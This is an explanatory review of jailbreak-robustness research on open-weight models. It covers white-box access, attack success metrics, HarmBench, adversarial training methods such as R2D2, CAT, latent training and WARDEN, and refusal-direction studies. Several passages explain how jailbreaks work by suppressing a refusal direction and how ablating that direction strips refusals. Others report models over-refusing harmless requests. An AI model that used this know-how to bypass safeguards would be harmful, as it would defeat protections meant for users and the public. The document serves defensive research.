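# The defensive value of open-weight models for research on jailbreak robustness

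## What are open weights, jailbreaks and white-box access?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download, run, inspect and alter it. Researchers often use these models to study jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Many defences against jailbreaks require a researcher to inspect a model's internals or retrain it, and the companies behind the strongest models rarely let outsiders do either. However, attackers can also download open-weight models and use them to practise attacks, or remove their safeguards.

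### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model is a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the network learns patterns from a very large body of data. In post-training, the developer refines the network's behaviour with examples and feedback. Both stages adjust the weights.

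Those weights are a file that stores what the model has learned. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The current leader among open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. That is about 26 times as many as the OpenAI model, and running it takes a correspondingly larger machine.

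"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's product or programming interface. Some developers of closed models also let customers retrain a model through the interface, but the weights stay on the company's servers.

A company that finds a problem in a closed model can patch it, restrict who uses it or switch it off. It gives up those options when it publishes the weights, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual misusers. But copies remain on private machines, and nobody can make their owners install a corrected version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,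 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. OpenAI acknowledged that it would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access after its own release.

### Refusals inside the model, filters around it

After pre-training, a model will continue almost any text it receives, harmful or not, so developers then give it refusal training. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If the raters favour refusals to harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones, the model learns roughly to tell the two kinds of request apart.

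This changes how the model responds to a request but does not reliably delete the knowledge needed to answer it. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to delete such knowledge, called unlearning, have been hard to make robust. Jailbreaks exploit the knowledge that remains. One crowd-sourced effort they cite gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train models to resist known attacks, while attackers look for new ones.

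Refusal training is a model-level defence in the terms of Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, meaning that it alters the model itself. System-level defences leave the model alone and put something around it, usually a filter that screens what users send in or what the model sends back. Filters were the most widely used defence in commercial products when they wrote. (An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state for signs of harmful use, falls somewhere between the two.)

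Whoever runs an open model controls both layers. Refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can remove it. A filter is separate software that does not come with the weights, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. OpenAI warned developers that in some settings they would have to add their own safeguards to match those around its products. Users of a closed model cannot remove either layer, so a defence that researchers develop on an open model may do more good on a closed one, provided that it works there and the closed model's developer adopts it.

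### What white-box access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of a system an outsider can reach. With black-box access, the outsider can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the outsider the whole model, including its weights, gradients and activations, and the ability to retrain it.

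Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. In principle, a developer could also give outsiders what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access by running the outsiders' tools on its own servers. The outsiders could then do nearly everything except copy the parameters.

A gradient measures how sensitive a quantity is to small changes in the numbers it depends on. For example, the gradient of the probability that a model refuses a request gives, for every weight, the rate at which that probability would rise or fall if the weight changed slightly. Researchers can also compute gradients for the numbers that represent the input. They can then use these gradients to choose changes to the input that are likely to make the model fail, whereas a black-box tester has to rely on trial and error. Adversarial training, which trains a model to respond safely to inputs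 altered to make it fail, needs a steady supply of such inputs, and gradients make them much easier to find.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for a token (a word or piece of a word) at a given layer. In OpenAI's larger open model, the main vector has 2,880 entries at each of the 36 layers. Access to activations lets a researcher look for a refusal direction, which is a direction in the space of activations that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Circuit breakers also require access to activations, because this defence trains a model by altering its internal states for harmful output so that generation breaks down.

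| What the access provides | What a researcher can do with it | Defence work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail | Adversarial training |
| Activations | Locate and alter the model's internal response to a harmful request | Refusal directions, circuit breakers, activation probes |
| Retraining | Change the weights and compare the model before and after | Adversarial training, circuit breakers, tests of whether safeguards survive tampering |
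| A fixed copy | Repeat a test on exactly the same model | Benchmarks, independent replication |

Besides speeding up testing, white-box access can give stronger evidence that a model lacks a flaw. A tester who can only query a model may find failures but can't prove there are none, however many harmless answers they collect. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tailor its answers to the user's views. A black-box auditor could only collect answers that seem free of it. An auditor with access to the model's activations could check whether any classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If none can, the model has little information about those politics to tailor its answers to. Casper and colleagues also argue that robustness to attacks on a model's internal states is stronger evidence of safety than robustness to text inputs, because some failures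 are easier to trigger by manipulating those states.

Some of the benefits of white-box access have not yet been proven. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models, including handwritten ones, compete with white-box methods. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that methods based on interpreting a model's internals were neither common nor known to match other ways of evaluating it. The argument from gradients and retraining is stronger, because adversarial training requires the ability to change weights.

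Experiments on closed models can be hard to replicate, and this problem gets less attention than it should. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how closed models change and old versions disappear. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can rerun the experiment on them.

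Outsiders also cannot separate a closed model from the systems around it, which is a subtler problem but a worse one for jailbreak research. If an attack fails, the cause might be refusal training, a hidden instruction that the company adds to each conversation, or a filter. To tell whether a particular defence works, a researcher has to know which of these stopped the attack.

Open weights let researchers keep using the same version of a model and run it without any added components. Differences in hardware and software can still change results, and explaining some of a model's behavior also requires the training data.

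### Attack success rate

The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for one harmful behaviour *y*, as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the inputs the attack produces, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to xᵢ, and c is a judge, usually another model, that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

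An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in several ways. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% under a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a judge that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers also read 50 selected replies from one of the models and found that 31 only restated the request.

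An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Some studies count a request as a success if any one of K tries succeeds. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works on 1% of tries reaches about 60% over 90 tries.

The choice of test requests can also make a success rate misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines an earlier evaluation that reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. It argues that the test requests did not represent real violations of the policy. A falling success rate is evidence for a defence only if the judge, the number of tries and the requests stay the same.

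### HarmBench

HarmBench was an attempt to standardise tests of automated attacks. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work, and found that the permitted length of a model's reply could by itself shift the measured success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and built a shared test bed of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that combine text with an image. The behaviours include cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, harassment and copyright violation. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of them, and the other 410 are reserved for testing.

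Some HarmBench behaviours come with a supporting document, to make them resemble tasks where a language model would really help a criminal. As a check, one of the researchers tried to carry out 20 of these behaviours, and 20 from each of two older collections, using only Google. The researcher succeeded with 55% and 50% of the behaviours from the older collections and none of the HarmBench ones.

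The first round of tests ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, 24 open and 9 closed. No attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within six model families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones, but robustness differed greatly between families. This suggests that training methods are more worth studying than model size, which is encouraging for researchers who can afford only small models.

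The benchmark also uses an open-weight model, a retrained Llama 2 13B, as its judge for most behaviours, because a closed judge might change without notice or become unavailable within a year.

Two of the benchmark's conventions limit what can be concluded from its scores. To measure safeguards separately from ability, it counts a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour as a success even if the result would not work, so a high score does not measure real harm. It also uses only the model's single most predictable reply to each input, so a low score is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who asks the same thing many times.

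### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are months, not years, behind the frontier, close enough that we can learn about it from the defences people test on them and the harm people do with them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open models on an index that combines many benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

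Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on those with private questions. The gap on private questions may be the fairer measure, since public questions can end up in training data. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

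These figures describe the best open models, which jailbreak experiments seldom use. For example, Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models with similar benchmark scores may also have different safeguards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that open-weight models are easier to study for safety research but also enable misuse that nobody can monitor. A defender can use the weights to develop a protection that may carry over to closed models. An attacker can use them to develop a jailbreak in the hope that it transfers to a closed model, or can retrain the open model to stop refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. Since both have the same access, the question is which of them gains more from it.

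## How does adversarial training use access to the weights?

Adversarial training depends more on white-box access than most defences do. The developer attacks the model, adjusts the weights so that the attack stops working, and repeats this hundreds of times as the model changes.

### The minimax objective

The method comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard objective as

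min_θ E [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with δ in T(x)

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x is an input and y is the correct output. The loss L is a number that grows as the output gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. The perturbation δ is a change to the input, chosen from a permitted set T(x). The inner step (max) holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer step (min) then holds that perturbation fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss.

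The inner step of adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find the changes that would increase the loss most. The outer step uses the gradient with respect to the weights, because a model has billions of weights and nobody could find a good update by trial and error. The steps have to alternate because an update that protects against one perturbation may leave the model vulnerable to another.

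Language models complicate the inner step in two ways. A request has many acceptable replies, so the search usually looks for the perturbation that makes one specific harmful reply most likely. Text also consists of separate tokens, so the search can't move a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. The developer can use the gradient to find promising substitutions but still has to run the model to test them, which is slow.

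### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues published an early solution, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), alongside HarmBench. Its inner step uses GCG, an automated attack that uses gradients to search for text that makes a chosen harmful reply likely. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, which was too long to start from scratch in every round. They therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them as the model changed. In each of 500 rounds, they drew eight attacks from the pool, ran five more steps of GCG on them and updated the model's weights. Every 50 rounds, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors.

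The outer step minimises the sum of three terms:

- The toward term, −log p(refusal), falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely under attack.
- The away term, −log(1 − p(harmful reply)), falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely under attack.
- The utility term is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, and it discourages the model from refusing everything.

GCG succeeded against R2D2, the adversarially trained model, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. But across all the attacks in HarmBench, the average success rate was lower against both Llama models than against R2D2.

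R2D2 learned to resist the kind of attack it trained on, but gained much less protection against jailbreaks in general. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model built on the same pre-trained network. GCG, the kind of attack used in R2D2's training, succeeded 88.7% of the time against Mistral 7B Instruct and 7.8% of the time against R2D2. For PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in readable prose, the rates were 69.5% and 59.9%. R2D2 also scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, compared with 7.60 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

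This comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two models also had different instruction tuning. Mistral's developer tuned the ordinary model with its own recipe, while Mazeika and colleagues tuned the adversarially trained one on a public set of conversations. Some of the gap in both safety and quality may come from that difference. The size of the quality gap is also uncertain, since Mazeika and colleagues gave the ordinary model an MT-Bench score of 6.5, which would make the gap 0.5 points instead of 1.6.

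PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is even less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 40%, while *MixAT* (2025), which introduced a later training method, reports 7.5%. The low figure may partly reflect R2D2's tendency to refuse even harmless requests. In the same tests, it answered only 30% of a set of harmless requests, all of which the undefended model answered. Xhonneux and colleagues had written those requests in the clipped style of HarmBench's harmful ones, and found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked more politely. Earlier tests had missed this because they measured usefulness without the formatting that chat models normally receive.

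### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, before processing it. Unlike a word, a vector can be changed slightly in any direction. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs these vectors rather than the text. The inner step takes ten gradient steps and limits the length of each perturbation to ε, which is between 5% and 10% of the size of a typical embedding. The resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

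R2D2 needed 2,565 forward passes through the model to compute one attack, plus five backward passes, which calculate gradients. CAT needed ten of each. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT reduced computation over a whole training run by a factor of at least 299.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training a model to resist perturbed embeddings, which nobody can type, also protects it against text-based attacks. They used three such attacks and 40 HarmBench requests on five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma, Phi-3-Mini, Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2). CAT improved average robustness on all five. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against the CAT version of Zephyr, though it still often worked against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. The most convincing evidence that the inner search for perturbations produces the robustness is a control experiment with CAPO, a related method that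 also perturbs embeddings. Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO but without the perturbations did not make it more robust.

CAT also uses a different away term. It adds log p(harmful reply) to the loss, where R2D2 adds −log(1 − p(harmful reply)). Leaving out the utility term, CAT's loss is

L = −log p(safe reply) + log p(harmful reply)

Suppose a model under perturbation gives the safe reply a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.6. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.61 − 0.51, or about 1.1. After some training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, and the loss is 0.11 − 4.61, or about −4.5. The last row of the table shows the result if training then continues to lower only the harmful reply's probability.

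| Stage | p(safe reply) | p(harmful reply) | CAT loss | R2D2 toward and away terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.01 | −4.5 | 0.1 |
| After more training | 0.9 | 0.0001 | −9.1 | 0.1 |

Between the last two rows, CAT's loss falls by another 4.6, but the model becomes only slightly safer because the harmful reply was already rare. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing the loss this way indefinitely while the model became less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off beyond which further improvement counts for only a thousandth as much. They set a similar cut-off for the toward term.

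R2D2's version cannot fall below zero, so it does not have this problem. But when Xhonneux and colleagues tried it with embedding perturbations, they could not produce a model that was both robust and useful.

The need for a cut-off seems to depend on what else limits changes to the model. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, removed the cut-offs from CAT and found that robustness improved. They also replaced the utility term with a penalty on any drift from the original model's predictions on harmless prompts.

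The second method from Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO, builds the restraint into the loss. It calculates

h = log [p_θ(safe) / p₀(safe)] − log [p_θ(harmful) / p₀(harmful)]

where p_θ is the probability under attack from the model in training, and p₀ is the probability from the original model without an attack. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting the developer chooses. So h measures how far training has tilted the balance towards the safe reply, and the loss penalises too much tilt as well as too little. If β is 0.25, for example, the target for h is 2, which means improving the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one by a factor of about 7.4. CAPO needs no separate set of harmless conversations. In the main tests, which covered only Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack.

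### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the model, to the activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions. The first, f_θ, turns the text into activations, and the second, g_θ, turns the activations into a reply. If a perturbation δ is added between them, the outer step becomes

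min_θ Σ L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y)

In the targeted version, the inner step chooses the perturbation δ to make a specific harmful reply as likely as possible. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the network, only at the token positions of the user's request. They reasoned that inner layers represent meaning more abstractly than the input does, so training there might do more to remove the mechanisms that produce harmful replies. Another variant removes the model's refusal direction during training instead of searching for δ.

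On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after further refusal training, and 0.9% when the researchers added both embedding and latent perturbations. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone and fell to 3.3% with the perturbations. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the latent perturbations.

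On Llama 2 7B, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found a smaller saving in processor time, about 36-fold. Pass counts don't reflect how many passes a processor can run in parallel, so the 299-fold figure for CAT may also overstate the practical saving. A 36-fold saving still matters a great deal to a university group, and every latent run took less than 12 hours on a single processor.

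Training with less compute did not by itself give broad protection. *MixAT* counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds. By that standard, attackers broke 77.5% of requests on the R2D2 version of Zephyr, 70% on the published CAT version, and between 52.5% and 97.5% on two latent versions. *MixAT* applies embedding perturbations to both the original requests and paraphrases of them. This brought the rate down to 15%.

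### ER-CAT: regularising the embeddings

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) set out to explain why perturbing embeddings during training protects against attacks written in text. They analysed a highly simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters some of those examples. The limit falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations, which is consistent with how CAT performs in practice.

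The limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Very large and very small values both weaken the guarantee. Fu and Wang therefore proposed embedding-regularised CAT (ER-CAT), which adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

β Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here σᵢ are the singular values, σ̄ is their average, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The proof covers only the simplified model, so experiments are needed to tell whether the penalty helps a real language model.

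The experiments tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters against six attacks, using 100 harmful requests and five tries per attack prompt. To measure usefulness, a judge model compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons each model won, adjusted for answer length, and the success rate of the GCG attack.

| Model | Wins, undefended | Wins, CAT | Wins, ER-CAT | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT |
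|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

ER-CAT recovered much of Vicuna's lost quality and some of Mistral's, but protected them slightly less against most attacks. It made Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 more robust with little loss of quality. On Llama 3.1, it reduced GCG's success rate by one point, while the model's share of comparisons won fell by 16 points.

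Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off overall, but the new penalty may not explain all of the improvement. They also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in plain CAT, and that change alone could preserve quality. They found no consistent effect when they varied β between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models.

The table also shows that plain CAT cut Mistral's win rate from 91% to 16%, a drop that multiple-choice tests of knowledge would probably not have detected.

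### WARDEN: concentrating on the hardest examples

CAT averages the loss over all its attacked examples, so a few on which the model still fails badly may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, proposed WARDEN, which gives those examples more weight. It replaces the average adversarial loss with

λr + (λ + κ) log E[exp(L / (λ + κ))]

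The setting r limits how unequal the weights on the examples can be, and the constant κ keeps training stable. The variable λ controls how sharply WARDEN favours hard examples, and training either learns it gradually or recalculates it at every step.

WARDEN in effect gives each example a weight proportional to exp(L / (λ + κ)), where L is the example's loss. If two examples have losses of 0 and 4, the harder one gets about 60% of the weight when λ + κ is 10 and about 98% when it is 1. WARDEN does not change the inner search, so developers can add it to CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

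Zhang and colleagues tested these combinations on Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 40 HarmBench requests and four types of attack. The table shows some of the larger changes and the share of harmless requests each model answered.

| Model and base method | Average attack success, before → after WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
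| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.6% | 100% → 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |

The Mistral results are good evidence for the method, particularly with CAPO, which had left the model vulnerable. The other two rows are weaker evidence, because a model that refuses half of all harmless requests will also refuse many harmful ones. A different way of setting λ on Llama 3 kept the harmless score at 100% but reduced attack success only to 4.5%.

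WARDEN's gains were too small to mean much when the base method was already strong. It lowered MixAT's average attack success rate on Zephyr from 1.25% to 0%, but with only 40 requests, the outcome of a single direct request changes the success rate for direct requests by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples does not guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in training.

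### Training on a wider range of attacks

Hu and colleagues argue that the main weakness is the narrow range of requests in the training data. They produced varied, natural-sounding prompts with a diffusion language model, which can generate requests to fit a given reply. They then applied CAT's perturbations to these prompts. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests with CAT, 94% with latent training and 36% with the new method.

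The attack that most often broke the older defences generated its prompts with the same technique that Hu and colleagues used to make their training data. None of the other attacks succeeded more than 13% of the time against CAT. Wider training data clearly helped against attacks that resembled it, but the experiment provides less evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, train a model against a varied set of internal perturbations. The inner step jointly learns up to 512 perturbations at an early layer, choosing them to cause large changes in a later layer that are different for each perturbation, without targeting any particular harmful reply. The outer step then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations while staying close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

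On Qwen2.5 7B, an attack that disguises requests as programming problems averaged a harmfulness score of 23.3 out of 100 against the original model. Targeted latent training reduced this only to 19.9, while the new method reduced it to 6.3. The new method also wrongly refused 12.5% of borderline but harmless requests, fewer than the 21.5% for targeted latent training but more than double the original model's 5.6%. Chen and colleagues also found that the 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as all 512, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

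The inner step can also work without gradients. *CHASE* (2026) trains an attacker model to rewrite requests, with only black-box access to its target, and then trains a defender on the results. The defender refuses too many harmless requests that involve fiction or role-play, which real jailbreaks often use as disguises. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker and defender together, and its Qwen2.5 7B defender became more robust when the attacker had 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Both methods still change the defender's weights in the outer step, so an outsider could not apply them to a closed model without its developer's help.

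## What has the study of refusal directions given defenders?

Adversarial training can make a model refuse more reliably even if no one knows what happens inside it when it refuses. Other researchers have looked for that process in the activations of open-weight models.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

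r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for the refusal direction, r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that most strongly controlled refusal and least affected other behaviour.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose a model produces these activations for four requests:

| Request | Activation | Projection on the refusal direction |
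|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful B | (6, 7) | 9.2 |
| Harmless A | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmless B | (3, 3) | 4.2 |

The harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2), so their difference, r, is (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation (a, b) on this direction is 0.6a + 0.8b, which averages 7.8 for the harmful requests and 2.8 for the harmless ones. If a new request produces the activation (5, 4), its projection is 6.2. That is closer to the harmful average, so the model will probably refuse.

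A direction could separate the two groups without influencing refusal. To check, Arditi and colleagues added r to the models' activations on 100 harmless requests. In the example above, this would move the average harmless activation from (2, 2) to (5, 6), the harmful average. The real models started refusing. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for three physical benefits of yoga, it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

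Suppressing the direction disables refusal, so its discovery also helped people who strip safeguards from open models. Arditi and colleagues argued that it made this only marginally easier, because retraining could already remove refusals. That now looks optimistic, since Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *INSEP* that one-click software for doing so is in circulation.

The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. They also warn that the finding may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

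### Jailbreaks suppress the same direction

Arditi and colleagues also examined how one jailbreak worked on Qwen 1.8B. The jailbreak, a string of text added to the end of a harmful request, reduced the request's projection on the refusal direction to about that of a harmless request. Random text of the same length did not. In the two-number example, this would be like moving the new request from (5, 4) to (3, 2), with a projection of only 3.4.

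*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, where four kinds of jailbreak all shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Resetting the projection onto that direction to its usual value for harmful requests mostly stopped the jailbreaks from working. This is better evidence than the shift alone because it shows that the jailbreaks depended on the shift.

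The finding suggested a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. In Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, they suppressed the refusal direction and trained the model to refuse anyway, instead of searching for the most damaging perturbation. ReFAT recalculates the direction every four training steps because it moves as the weights change. By their count, ReFAT needs about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 and ten times fewer than continuous or latent adversarial training. The table shows attack success rates before and after.

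| Model | PAIR | Suppressing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.9% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 21.8% | 85.6% → 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4% → 8.8% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

The models remained about as willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Against GCG on Llama 3 8B, ReFAT did slightly worse than both continuous and latent adversarial training. Some attacks still worked by getting the model to use Italian or slang, probably because Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions.

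Other groups have had trouble reproducing these results. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably match its published figures. Brugere and colleagues trained their own version on eight models, and five of them scored worse on a combined measure of safety and usefulness than they did with no defence. Their version may differ from the original, but the difficulty of reproducing ReFAT limits its usefulness to other defenders.

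### The direction after latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's inner layers, concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. One might expect such training to spread refusal across many directions, making it harder to suppress.

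They took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, calculated the difference in activations within each pair, and measured how much of the variation in those differences lay along a few main directions. They then suppressed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Variation along first direction | Variation along second direction | Requests still refused |
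|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent training concentrated about three-quarters of the variation in two directions. The resulting model was more resistant to a refusal direction taken from the original model, but its own direction was the most effective one tested against all three versions. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training gives a model a cleaner representation of refusal, which an attacker with the weights can exploit. However, the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not establish that latent training weakened the model, though it does show that training on embeddings did better.

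This result may also depend on the version of the method. Abbas and colleagues used an early version, which does not aim its perturbations at particular harmful replies. When Coalson and Hong tested the later, targeted version, suppressing the refusal direction succeeded on 7% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 66.5% for the original model. On Llama 3 8B, however, it still succeeded on 51.5% of requests.

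### One direction or many?

Arditi and colleagues found one direction that was enough to control refusal, but others could exist. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradients, rather than comparing averages, to look for directions that control refusal while leaving replies to harmless requests unchanged.

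They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are perpendicular directions and none of the λ's is negative. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), for example, the cone is every direction pointing up, right or anywhere in between. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

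Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because changing one at an early layer can alter the other at a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, which they call representational independence. It requires that suppressing either direction leave the model's use of the other unchanged throughout the network. They found several refusal directions that passed this test.

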